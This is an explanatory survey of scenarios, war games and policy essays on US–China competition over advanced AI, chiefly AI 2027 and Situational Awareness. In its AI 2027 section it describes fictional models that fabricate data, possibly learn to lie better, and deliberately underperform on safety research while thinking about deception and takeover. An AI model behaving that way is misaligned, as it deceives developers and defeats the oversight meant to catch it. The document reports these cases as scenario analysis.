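# How scenarios and war games depict US–China competition over advanced AI

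## What these scenarios and exercises are, and what they have to assume

Since about 2020, researchers, forecasters and think tanks have written scenarios and run role-play exercises in which the United States and China compete to build AI that outperforms people. These often refer to two levels of capability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do roughly all the cognitive work a human expert can do, and superintelligence is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Authors differ on how capable AI must be to count as AGI, and this changes the advice. In an exercise run by RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, players advised a fictional president on a Chinese crash programme to reach AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that how much time players thought they had left to act depended on what each of them took "AGI" to mean.

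In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) trace role-play exercises to the Prussian war games of the late 18th century. They apply the method to AI because forecasters can extrapolate from trends when they expect small changes, but a large technological step breaks those trends, and the outcome also depends on how governments and companies react to one another. Scenario writers and game designers therefore have to make assumptions where there is no data yet, starting with how fast AI improves and how a frightened government behaves.

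### What each kind of work can claim

The best-known work, AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, is a forecast told as a story. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, month by month as AI takes over AI research. The small nonprofit team behind it aims for predictive accuracy and says it is not making recommendations. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the team, told the interviewer Jasmine Sun that this aim separates such a forecast from fiction, which people mostly write to entertain or to prove a point. Readers can check a forecast against events only if they know what the forecasters claimed. When the team published *AI 2027*, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not, were somewhat later. A story with many specific steps is also less probable than any one of those steps,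 so a wrong detail is weak evidence against the forecast unless the rest of the story depends on it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* is a book-length essay arguing for a policy. Lawfare describes Aschenbrenner as a former OpenAI employee who expects AGI as soon as 2027 and thinks the first country to reach superintelligence will gain a decisive advantage. His predictions serve as premises for a conclusion about what Washington must do, so his argument depends on whether they hold and whether the conclusion follows from them. Lawfare adds that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis.

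The AI 2027 team later wrote a different type of scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which shows what they want governments to do. They describe it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments act together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The team claims only that this is plausible enough to aim for. Governments could ignore the plan without proving it wrong. To refute it, a critic would have to show that some step could not happen, or would not work if it did.

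Some think tanks publish several futures side by side. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), offers five that officials can test a policy against. CFG is unusually open about how it built them. The team picked nine yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, which gives 512 possible combinations. It then removed those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest. It excluded every world with an escalating US–China race but without AI that can speed up AI research at least threefold, because it doubted that governments would treat AI as a security priority without such AI. The absence of such worlds from the final set therefore reflects a judgement made at the start and is not a finding.

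In a tabletop exercise, participants play officials, states or companies and decide how to respond to events. Avin and colleagues ran more than 30 such exercises over two years, with between 3 and 70 players. A typical game had four to eight turns, each representing a year or two. Players negotiated and chose secret and public actions, and then a facilitator told them what had happened. A later version had eight fixed roles, including the American and Chinese presidents and their defence chiefs, and used dice to decide whether research projects succeeded. The pace of technology in these games is therefore set by the organisers or by chance, and the evidence an exercise can offer is a record of the players' choices.

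Avin and colleagues cite experiments by Green, Graefe and Armstrong in which people, including experts, were asked to imagine themselves as a party to a conflict and predicted its decisions badly. Groups who took the roles and interacted did much better. The researchers could compare these predictions with what the real parties had decided, which nobody can yet do for a race to superintelligence. Rich Girven of RAND says the goal of its two-hour exercises is preparedness rather than prediction. By the time he wrote, RAND had run 52 sessions drawn from nine crisis scenarios.

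An exercise's starting position needs as much scrutiny as its outcome. The forecast in *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. The AI Futures Project's current exercise, described on its *About Us* page, begins in April 2027 of that forecast, when an American company has just automated coding and China has already stolen the model. Every run leads to cyberattacks, some to an invasion of Taiwan, and a few to a world war. These runs can show how players behave after a theft, but they aren't evidence that the theft will happen, because the exercise assumes it from the start.

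Formal models reduce the contest to choices and payoffs. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a newsletter issue, introduces the subject through the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each government can race or hold back. If both hold back, each scores 3; if both race, each scores 1; if only one races, it scores 4 and its rival scores 0. Racing then scores higher whatever the rival does, so both race and score 1 when they could have scored 3. Now suppose that racing alone also endangers the racer, because it may lose control of what it builds, and its score drops from 4 to 2. Holding back becomes the best reply to a rival who holds back, and the result depends on whether each side trusts the other to do so. The numbers are invented, and other evidence is needed to establish which payoffs governments believe they face, because a model can only prove what follows from the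 payoffs it assumes.

### The concepts

Compute is the stock of AI chips used to train and run models, and the calculation they provide. The United States restricts China's access to compute through export controls that forbid the sale of the most capable chips. In *AI 2027*, China holds about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, made up of smuggled chips, older chips it bought, and domestic chips about three years behind. The shortage holds DeepCent back for the rest of the story. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects electricity to become a tighter limit than chips. This would favor China, which in a decade has added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. Export controls therefore matter much more in *AI 2027* than in Aschenbrenner's chapter.

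Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it. In AI 2027 they amount to a file of about three terabytes, so a thief has to get a large amount of data out undetected. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training better models, and a person can remember them and pass them on. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner compares them to the methods of quantitative trading firms, where people told him that an hour's conversation could give a competitor enough to wipe out the firm's advantage. RAND researchers also judge algorithmic secrets far harder to contain than weights, because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people. Stolen weights give a country a finished model immediately. It would still have to train a model to use stolen methods, so a country short of compute gains less from them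 at first, though it can reuse them for later models.

The lead is how many months the front-runner is ahead of its rival in capability. If a Chinese company can do in October what an American one could do in April, the lead is six months. Outsiders can usually compare only released models, which AI Futures Project estimates are months behind what companies have in-house. Much of the argument about safety depends on the size of the lead. Aschenbrenner thinks developers may need to stop for perhaps six months at a critical moment to make sure their systems are safe. After such a pause, developers who had a two-year lead would still be 18 months ahead, while those who had a two-month lead would be four months behind.

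A lead can grow or shrink once AI does the research. The research speed-up is how many times faster a developer improves its algorithms with AI help than without it. At a speed-up of 1.5, a week's work yields what would otherwise take a week and a half. By August 2027 in AI 2027, the Chinese developer DeepCent is two months behind the American developer OpenBrain and has a speed-up of 10, compared with OpenBrain's 25. Each month, OpenBrain then makes 25 months' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress and DeepCent makes 10. Although a two-month lead looks small, the capability gap widens by 15 months' worth of ordinary progress every month.

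This reasoning has a limit, which AI 2027 acknowledges, because research runs into diminishing returns and eventually into hard limits. Suppose those hard limits lie five years of ordinary research away. A leader with a steady 25-fold speed-up would reach them in 2.4 months, while a follower with a 10-fold speed-up would need six. Even if both start level, the follower would catch up between three and four months after the leader reaches the limits, and the leader's advantage in algorithms would then be gone. Compute still matters throughout, since the speed-up applies only to algorithms, which AI 2027 credits with about half of current progress.

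Whether a few months are enough depends on what a government can do in that time. A decisive military advantage lets its holder defeat a rival without serious losses and, in the strongest versions of the claim, disable the rival's nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner's example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which he credits the American-led coalition with a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. The coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 in a 100-hour ground war. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, or possibly only months, could have the same effect. The war is good evidence of what a large gap in fielded weapons does. But the coalition had spent decades designing, building and deploying those weapons, and Iraq had no nuclear deterrent. The example doesn't show how fast a lead in AI would become a lead in equipment, which is the step the argument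 most depends on.

Misalignment means that an AI system has goals other than those its developers meant to give it. It is a difficult problem partly because it is hard to detect. In AI 2027, a model sometimes fabricates data, and its developers train it to be honest until they record fewer incidents. They can't tell whether the model has become more honest or better at lying.

### Four questions for every work

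Scenarios and exercises have to assume what can be stolen, because that determines the size of the lead and often the plot. AI Futures Project judged that no American AI project was on track to secure its models against theft by states by 2027. In RAND's exercise Two Moonshots, players faced a Chinese crash programme that aimed to reach AGI with $200 billion of China's own money.

The scenarios and exercises also depict what each side might do when it fears losing. The AI Futures Project expects the race to end in war, a deal or effective surrender, because the country behind will not passively let itself be overtaken for good. Predd and colleagues report that players in the RAND sessions who thought the first country to reach AGI would keep a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive measures, even at some risk to stability between the two powers.

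A scenario that relies on a US–China agreement has to assume that the two countries can reach one and that each can verify, or check, that the other is keeping it. Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful" because either side could break out and reach superintelligence first, and each would fear that the other was about to. AI 2040 assumes that such a treaty can work. Rodriguez and Cox summarise it as a verified deal between the two countries to ban runaway intelligence explosions, the self-accelerating research described above. Both positions depend on how long a secret breakout would take compared with how long an inspector would need to notice it.

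The last question is what the author counts as catastrophe: losing to the rival, war, or loss of control over AI. Aschenbrenner most fears a victory for the Chinese Communist Party, though he also fears self-destruction in a close race. In one of the two endings of AI 2027, a misaligned system kills everyone, regardless of which country owns it. The answer to this question tends to determine the answers to the others. RAND's players all had the same briefing, yet those most worried about falling behind China wanted to slow China or speed up America, while those most worried about safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

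### The works by date

- **February 2020:** Avin and colleagues publish their account of the first role-plays, from which the game Intelligence Rising grew.
- **June 2024:** Aschenbrenner publishes *Situational Awareness*.
- **March 2025:** Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the claim that states will deter each other from seizing AI dominance by threatening sabotage.
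- **April 2025:** AI Futures Project publishes AI 2027.
- **2025:** CFG publishes its five futures, which take in events up to April of that year.
- **14 October 2025:** RAND reports on six runs of Two Moonshots, the first of its published Day After exercises.
- **22 October 2025:** Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on four runs of RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario.
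- **December 2025:** RAND's newsletter presents the race to AGI as a problem of competition or cooperation.
- **6 April 2026:** Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, report on ten RAND exercises about a pandemic from an AI-designed virus.
- **14 May 2026:** The AI company Anthropic releases two scenarios for AI leadership in 2028, which Fudan University summarises as a warning about gaps in chip controls.
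- **9 July 2026:** AI Futures Project publishes AI 2040: Plan A, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reports as a call to slow the race.

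## Situational Awareness and the case for a national AGI project

A national project is a government-led or government-directed effort to build AGI. Its advocates usually compare it with the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years before Aschenbrenner's essay took it into the mainstream in June 2024. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, spreads the argument over several chapters. Put in order, it has five premises and a conclusion:

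1. It is "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI will be able to do the work of an AI researcher.
2. Hundreds of millions of such systems could then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, and superintelligence would soon follow.
3. The first country to have superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, even over a rival with nuclear weapons.
4. China can compete, because it can build power plants and data centres faster than the United States and steal the algorithms it lacks.
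5. American AI companies can't keep their secrets from Chinese intelligence, and no private company could do so against an all-out effort.
6. Therefore the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

### How he supports the premises

Aschenbrenner gets his date by extending trends. Developers increase their training compute by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, each year. Better algorithms, which get the same result from less compute, contribute about as much again. Together these give tenfold annual growth in what he calls effective compute, or 10,000-fold over four years. His estimate for the four years to the end of 2027 is about 100,000-fold, which requires somewhat faster growth than these rounded rates. He also expects further gains from "unhobbling", changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it tools.

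Aschenbrenner links effective compute to AGI by comparing GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-school student. He argues that another jump of that size could produce something like an expert colleague. He concedes that comparing AI with human intelligence is "difficult and flawed". His better evidence is the poor record of people who doubted the trends. When researchers released MATH, a set of competition problems, in 2021, GPT-3 solved about 5% of them, and the researchers thought that simply making models larger would not be a practical way to solve the rest. The best models solved 50% by mid-2022 and more than 90% by the time he wrote.

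The second premise is that ten years of algorithmic progress will fit into one, which implies that research speeds up at least tenfold. A tenfold speed-up is less than half of what AI 2027 gives its American company in August 2027.

In the Situational Awareness chapter on the free world, Aschenbrenner goes well beyond the Gulf War comparison. He suggests that better sensors could find the quietest nuclear submarines, that swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage an enemy's nuclear forces, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow things down. A commenter on *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts the drone idea because anything that small could carry very little battery. The commenter still finds it plausible that AGI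 would affect nuclear deterrence in other ways.

His case that China can compete starts with chips. He estimates that Huawei's 910B costs two to three times as much as an equivalent Nvidia chip for the same performance, and he thinks China could absorb the difference. Making the logic chip accounts for less than 5% of what Nvidia charges for a processor, and processors account for only 50 to 60% of the cost of a data centre. On these figures, tripling the cost of making the logic chip would add at most about 6% to the cost of a data centre. The calculation doesn't cover how many chips China can make, which he calls "a critical open question".

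Aschenbrenner expects American companies' lead in algorithms to be worth 10 or even 100 times more compute in a few years. Export controls raise the cost of compute for Chinese companies perhaps threefold, so stolen algorithms could give China more than the controls take away. He rejects the objection that a thief would lack the practical know-how to use them, arguing that Chinese companies already know how to run large training runs and are missing only a recipe that somebody could explain in an hour's call.

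The Situational Awareness chapter on securing the labs gives the most detail about what a government would have to do. Aschenbrenner points out that Google DeepMind, which he thinks may have the best security of any AI company, put itself at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4. In his reading, a company would need level 3 to hold off a state like North Korea, and level 4 to have any chance against a top-priority effort by the most capable states. An unnamed security expert told him that even after a private crash programme, China could probably still steal the weights of an AGI if it made this its first priority, and that getting the probability down to single digits would take something close to a government project.

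Aschenbrenner lists the security measures this would involve: data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases, researchers working in secure government-style rooms, constant monitoring of staff, and approval from several people before anyone runs code. Companies can't threaten employees with prison for leaking, and they lack the intelligence agencies' experience of attacks by other states. He also thinks commercial competition discourages them from trying, because a company that slowed its work by 10% for security would lose ground to its American rivals, even though the country would be far better off accepting the delay and keeping its secrets.

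### What the lead is for

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to be far enough ahead to be able to slow down. With a lead of one or two years, he argues, it could use part of that lead to pause or to move a large share of its compute to research on controlling AI. If the lead is only one or two months, he expects both countries to rush through automated AI research without stopping, and he thinks even an American win would probably be pyrrhic.

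*IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, describes a hypothetical choice in which safety measurements on a new system look ambiguous and somebody proposes delaying the next training run by three months. Then intelligence arrives that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead.

The argument assumes that a long lead gives developers enough time to make their systems safe. Aschenbrenner thinks controlling AI systems much smarter than people is an unsolved but solvable problem, but he doesn't show that two years would be enough to solve it. A lead helps only if developers can finish the safety work within it, or if the leader can use the time to negotiate a longer delay.

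Aschenbrenner would have the United States offer China and other adversaries a deal, but only once it is clear that the United States will win. Washington would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects, accept limits on technology with military uses, and make safety commitments. His models are Atoms for Peace, under which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. He also proposes a closer alliance among democracies, citing the Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb and agreed not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent.

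Aschenbrenner thinks China would accept the offer because it would have no better option, and he hopes this would prevent a last attempt to sabotage the American effort. But China would have to believe that it had lost, which requires the United States to show some of the capabilities it is trying hard to hide. China would also have to trust a promise of non-interference from a country that, by his own account, could soon destroy China's nuclear weapons without serious losses. He doesn't explain what would make the United States keep that promise. A Chinese government that distrusted the promise might prefer to act earlier, while it still could, and Aschenbrenner expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes.

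### The premise that carries the conclusion

Aschenbrenner writes that in some sense "security alone is sufficient to necessitate the government project". The rest of his argument also depends mainly on security. A later date for AGI would only delay the need for a project, and doubts about China's own research would matter little if China could steal what it needed. But if American companies could protect their secrets, most of the case for a project would no longer hold, because the United States would keep the algorithmic advantage he expects it to have by default and could have a comfortable lead without one.

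Two of Aschenbrenner's other reasons for a national project would still hold. He doesn't want an AI company's chief executive to control what he expects to be the most powerful weapon in the world, and he thinks that person might even be able to overthrow the government. He argues that courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have constrained American governments for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". He also doubts that competing companies would slow down together when safety required it. Regulation could address both problems if there were time. He rejects it because he expects a year in which the situation changes every week, so this part of his case depends on very fast progress.

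The need for security also does not by itself justify the national project that *Situational Awareness* proposes. It gives the government a reason to vet staff, guard data centres and share what its agencies know. The government could do all this at several separate companies, although they would be harder to protect than one. Merging the laboratories and getting trillions of dollars from Congress can be justified only by the further claim that America must pool its scientists and chips to stay ahead.

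*Situational Awareness* envisions a joint venture of AI companies, cloud providers and the government rather than outright nationalisation, with a relationship like the one between the Department of Defense and Boeing. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the Senate might confirm the officials in charge. The paper notes that private companies would still have a larger role than they have ever had with a weapon of mass destruction. It is hard to say what would prove the forecast wrong, since "some form of government AGI project" could mean anything from defence contracts to a new Los Alamos.

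Aschenbrenner insists that the national project is a forecast, and that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive". The forecast depends on officials reacting as he expects, and he offers two precedents. In early 2020 the American government dismissed the danger of Covid for weeks, and then Congress spent more than 10% of GDP. After Einstein wrote to Roosevelt about the atomic bomb in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money, and the full programme began only in December 1941. In both cases the government moved late and then very fast, but harm had already begun, from an epidemic or a world war. Aschenbrenner expects a comparable shock from AI, perhaps a frightening demonstration or the discovery that Chinese spies are inside the laboratories. Without such a shock, the precedents give little reason to expect a project by the dates he predicts.

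*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts as plausible that more investment will produce AGI and that AGI will be essential to military competition, but denies that the government must therefore take over the research.

### Other proposals, and what Washington did

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended what *America's Superintelligence Project* calls a "Manhattan Project for AGI". The recommendation showed that the idea had spread beyond the AI industry, but it did not bind Congress.

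*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) followed a year of work on how such a project might operate. It also starts from security, claiming that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory. Like Aschenbrenner, it treats sabotage as a danger alongside theft, and warns that the project would be hard to set up and protect. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) assumes that a government has already taken direct control of AGI development, and proposes four priorities and seven safety features for reducing the risks. This fills a gap in Aschenbrenner's case, since he says that almost nobody has worked out how to make a project competent and admits he isn't confident that it would be.

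Anthropic wants a lead about as long as the one Aschenbrenner wants, and for similar reasons, but it would leave AI development to companies rather than a national project. In its scenarios for 2028, it argues that America and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they acted against export-control evasion and distillation attacks, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a rival's. It adds that such a lead would strengthen efforts to work with Chinese experts on AI safety. As an AI company, Anthropic would gain from the restrictions it recommends, which is a reason to check its claims about Chinese copying against other evidence.

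Some observers saw Stargate, a private data-centre venture with its main site in Texas, as the nearest thing to the Project. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* describes it as a step towards the Manhattan Project that Aschenbrenner both expects and calls for. Investors had committed roughly $100 billion a year to Stargate, which is about 0.4% of American GDP, the same share that the Manhattan and Apollo programmes each cost at their peaks. But the companies behind Stargate decide what to build with it, so it provides the industrial mobilisation that Aschenbrenner wanted without the government chain of command.

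Two years on, Aschenbrenner's forecasts about technology had done much better than his forecasts about government. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review on a personal blog, found that by 21 May 2026 most of the technology and infrastructure forecasts it checked had come true, gained supporting evidence or stayed on track. Those categories are generous, because a forecast that is on track can still fail. He had also expected the leading companies to merge, Congress to appropriate trillions and the democracies to form a coordinated coalition, but none of this had happened. The US government had not used the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private industry for national defence, to start a national AGI project. It had also loosened the export controls that he had praised as "incredibly prescient".

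This record doesn't yet refute Aschenbrenner's timeline, in which the mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027 and the Project would be under way between late 2026 and 2028. It does count against his proposed mechanism, in which officials would gradually come to support the Project as AI grew more capable. By May 2026, AI had advanced roughly as he predicted, but policy had in some respects moved in the opposite direction. He also forecast that American companies would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. That forecast is harder to assess because a successful theft of methods may leave no public trace.

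### Does the essay create the race it describes?

*Against Aschenbrenner* argues that *Situational Awareness* is dangerous because persuading Americans that they are in a race for survival makes them behave as if they were. This objection would apply even if every forecast in the essay came true.

The argument uses securitisation theory, which studies how an issue comes to count as a matter of security. Someone with authority declares that something threatens a group's survival, the audience accepts this, and measures that would normally be unthinkable become acceptable. The size of the harm alone doesn't determine whether this happens. If air pollution from a power station near a border killed ten people a year in the neighbouring country, nobody would expect that country to bomb the site, but many people would expect it to if a missile launched from there killed five.

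The political scientist Nathan Sears applied the theory to threats facing all of humanity. His 2023 dissertation covers ten cases, including the international control of atomic energy, biological weapons, the ozone hole and climate change. In each, people who presented the danger as a threat to humanity competed with people who presented it as a matter of national survival. When the national survival argument prevailed, states tended to build up their own power and leave the shared danger in place. Governments accepted restraint when the argument about humanity had more success, as with the ozone hole and, to some extent, biological weapons.

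*Against Aschenbrenner* places the essay firmly on the national side. It counts 31 uses of "national security" and 6 of "humanity". Of the 7 uses of "existential", 3 describe a race with China and only 1 clearly refers to the danger of AGI to humanity. These counts show what Aschenbrenner emphasises, but not what effect he has. The more important claim is that if officials accept his view and the government funds the Project because national survival depends on winning, it will find it hard to stop when it is ahead. It might then never use its lead to give safety work more time, as it was supposed to. American officials in the Cold War feared a "missile gap" that did not exist, and the Manhattan Project carried on after the German bomb programme had failed.

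The critique adds that Aschenbrenner underrates the danger of war. If China believed that an American project would neutralize its nuclear deterrent, it would have a strong reason to attack first, and a project of that size would be difficult to hide. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang build their theory of deterrence by sabotage on a similar point. The same fear could make an agreement easier. Neither country has superintelligence yet, and neither can be sure of winning, so both might prefer to stop pursuing it. By contrast, the United States already had the bomb when it proposed international control of atomic energy in the 1946 Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union would not give up building its own while the Americans had one.

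Aschenbrenner's defenders can answer that a warning doesn't cause the thing it warns of. One commenter on the critique argues that his claims are empirical and that there is nothing wrong with making them if they are true. Chinese and American officials can see AI revenues and capabilities for themselves. Sears's own findings give this answer some support. The abstract of his dissertation, in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, names consensus or rivalry between the great powers as the central factor in whether states act on such threats. If rivalry already exists, one essay may matter little. Aschenbrenner's widely read call for a national project had not produced one by May 2026, which also suggests that the essay's influence was limited.

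Aschenbrenner also gives advice, so he can't rely entirely on the claim that he is only describing what he expects to happen. He writes that if the Project is inevitable, "earlier seems better", because the government would need a couple of years to improve security and prepare its officials. This advice makes sense only if persuasion can change when the Project starts, and if it can, he has some responsibility for how an earlier start would affect the US–China rivalry.

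Aschenbrenner has a better answer on whether a government would use its lead to pause. Private companies also have reasons not to stop, and no single company can slow the others down, but a government in charge of all of them could. If officials are willing to pause, the Project is therefore better than an unregulated commercial race. This argument doesn't make it better than an agreement with China to slow down, which Aschenbrenner dismisses because he thinks either side could too easily break the agreement and race ahead.

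### The doubts about the timeline

In *AI Timelines and National Security*, published by Lawfare in August 2024, Kannegieter (2024) criticized the 2027 date and argued that Aschenbrenner had assumed away four problems. The first was that GPT-4 was not as capable as a bright high-school student, since it could not do many jobs such a student could. The second was that language models matched patterns and did not reason. The third was that developers might run out of good training data, with one median estimate putting the end of high-quality public data at 2028. The fourth was that nobody knew how to stop models from making things up, which would make an AI useless as a researcher because each result would build on the last.

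Kannegieter noted that GPT-4 never got more than 10% of multiplications right once the numbers reached five digits. To rebut Aschenbrenner's claim that AI was running out of tests, he cited the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles meant to test reasoning about unfamiliar problems. The best model scored 43% on ARC in July 2024, while people averaged 84%. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 87.5%. Kannegieter had offered ARC as a sign of a lasting barrier, but as with MATH, the barrier proved temporary.

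That doesn't settle the larger dispute, because a model can score well on puzzles and still be unreliable on long research projects. Much expert knowledge also still exists only in people's heads, so developers can't train on it. Kannegieter thought solving these problems would take new methods and more time than Aschenbrenner allowed. As of late 2026, Aschenbrenner's 2027 deadline has not passed.

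Kannegieter's argument about policy depends less on the benchmarks. He argued that if AGI were three years away, a government could justify almost anything to win, including nationalising laboratories and shutting out foreign researchers. Ten years would give scientists time to make progress on safety and governments time to build some trust. At the time, surveyed AI researchers thought work like their own would not have a 50% chance of being automated until about 2060, although Kannegieter noted concerns that non-response might have skewed the survey. If leaders act on a date that is too early, they may take emergency measures that aren't needed and drive away the people who could help.

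Aschenbrenner would reply that preparation takes years, so it has to begin before anyone is sure. New hardware and data-centre designs for protecting weights need several rounds of testing. If AGI in three or four years is a real possibility, waiting for certainty means the weights will be ready before the defences. This argument is persuasive for security, because better protection would still be useful if AGI came in 2035. It is much weaker for merging the companies and putting the economy on a war footing, which could do enormous damage if done a decade early.

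## AI 2027: one theft, a two-month lead and two endings

In AI 2027, the American lead over China is two months, much less than the year or two that Aschenbrenner wants. American officials see evidence that their best model is working against them and must decide whether to stop using it while a Chinese company is close behind. AI Futures Project wrote an ending for each choice.

### How the team wrote it

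Kokotajlo and his four co-authors wrote the scenario in order, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started again many times before they had a story they found plausible. AI Futures Project also drew on tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work.

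The two endings differ in their standing as forecasts. The team wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible at each step. For the slowdown ending, they started with a fixed outcome, in which people stay in control, and looked for the most likely path to it from the officials' decision.

The team thinks slowing down is the better choice at the branching point, but rejects many of the other decisions in both endings. It later published its recommendations in AI 2040. Axios reported that the team believes people can slow superintelligence but can't prevent it.

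The forecast also becomes more speculative over time. Up to the end of 2026, the team mostly extended existing trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. During 2027, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming people at every task. The team thinks this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. From October 2027, the team is also guessing what systems cleverer than any human would do, which it compares to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. Nearly all the diplomacy between Washington and Beijing takes place in this more speculative part.

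### From six months behind to two

In mid-2026, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. China has 12% of the world's AI compute, equivalent to 3 million Nvidia H100 chips, which is twice as much compute as it had a year before. Of the 1.5 million H100 equivalents added, AI Futures Project expects 800,000 to come from the Chinese company Huawei, 450,000 from smuggling and 250,000 from legal imports. China still has far less compute than the American companies.

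China's General Secretary has long been suspicious of software companies, but he now commits to AI and begins to nationalise the research. Chinese companies at first share only ideas, but by the end of the year they also share model weights and divide work between their data centres. The best researchers gradually join a single collective led by DeepCent. The government sends more than 80% of new AI chips to a guarded zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. American companies have many more chips but divide them among competing projects, so centralisation is China's one advantage.

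China is also falling behind in algorithms, because AI now helps to develop them and Chinese models are weaker. Its intelligence agencies think they could steal an OpenBrain model, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. They could take the current model, Agent-1, which at the start of the year was speeding up OpenBrain's algorithmic research by 50%, but they decide to wait for a better one, at the risk of being unable to steal it. By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of research, and in February China steals it. The team argues in a separate security forecast that such a theft is realistic.

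The American president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do no serious immediate damage. By now 40% of China's AI compute is in the guarded zone, cut off from outside networks. Both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan to show resolve.

The theft gives China a finished model but no extra chips. In March, thousands of copies of Agent-2 help OpenBrain build Agent-3, which writes code better than any human. China's last spy in the company reveals how Agent-3 works and what OpenBrain is planning next, but the Americans then catch the spy by wiretapping employees. After that, China has to train its own models. By August, DeepCent is two months behind, and AI makes its research 10 times faster, compared with 25 times at OpenBrain. China has 10% of the world's AI compute, while OpenBrain has 20% and all American companies together have 70%.

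The models other American companies release in July only come near what OpenBrain had in January, so after the theft OpenBrain's closest competitor appears to be Chinese. This helps explain why a dispute about safety inside one company turns into a dispute about national security.

In August the White House tightens export controls, prepares to take other companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain if America's lead is in danger, and asks the Pentagon how it would attack data centres in China. American diplomats consider what an arms-control treaty for AI might look like, but officials would rather increase the lead. In Beijing, the hawks want to act against Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC still produces more than 80% of American AI chips, and even the doves propose stealing another model. China's leaders can see that they are losing, so they approach American diplomats about a treaty,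 but no agreement results.

### The vote in October

In September OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which speeds up the company's research 50-fold. Safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is deliberately doing poor work on research that could expose its goals. When they add random noise to the model, it gets better at some of these tasks, as though the noise had disrupted an effort to fail. Tools that monitor its internal activity also suggest that it is processing ideas about deception and takeover when its work doesn't call for them, though each of these findings could have an innocent explanation.

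In October a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. European leaders demand a pause, and China joins them. The White House sets up a committee of OpenBrain's leaders and government officials to oversee the company, and they must decide whether it may keep using Agent-4.

The worried researchers tell the committee that Agent-4 may be misaligned, that the whole project now depends on it, and that years of progress are happening in weeks. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. They argue that a pause would give up the American lead unless the United States could cripple the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiate a last-minute treaty. They consider both extreme and unlikely, but they have not tried to negotiate a treaty, even though China asked for one in August and has just called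 publicly for a pause.

The two-month gap is the main argument for continuing, because the committee can't settle the safety question quickly. If OpenBrain switched Agent-4 off and rebuilt from an older model, it would probably end up level with DeepCent at best. Some members also have personal reasons to find the argument convincing. AI Futures Project points out that the company's leaders and senior defence officials stand to lose a lot of power if they slow down.

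However, DeepCent might need more than two months to close the two-month gap. At August's speeds, it would need five months to make the algorithmic progress that OpenBrain makes in two, although better models would probably increase its speed-up along the way and shorten that time. In the slowdown ending, it catches up in about two months, partly because OpenBrain has gone back to a weaker model. The committee might have had more time than it thought, but it couldn't reliably tell how much.

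In one ending of AI 2027, the oversight committee votes 6 to 4 to continue. In the other, two members switch sides and it votes 6 to 4 to slow down.

### If the committee continues

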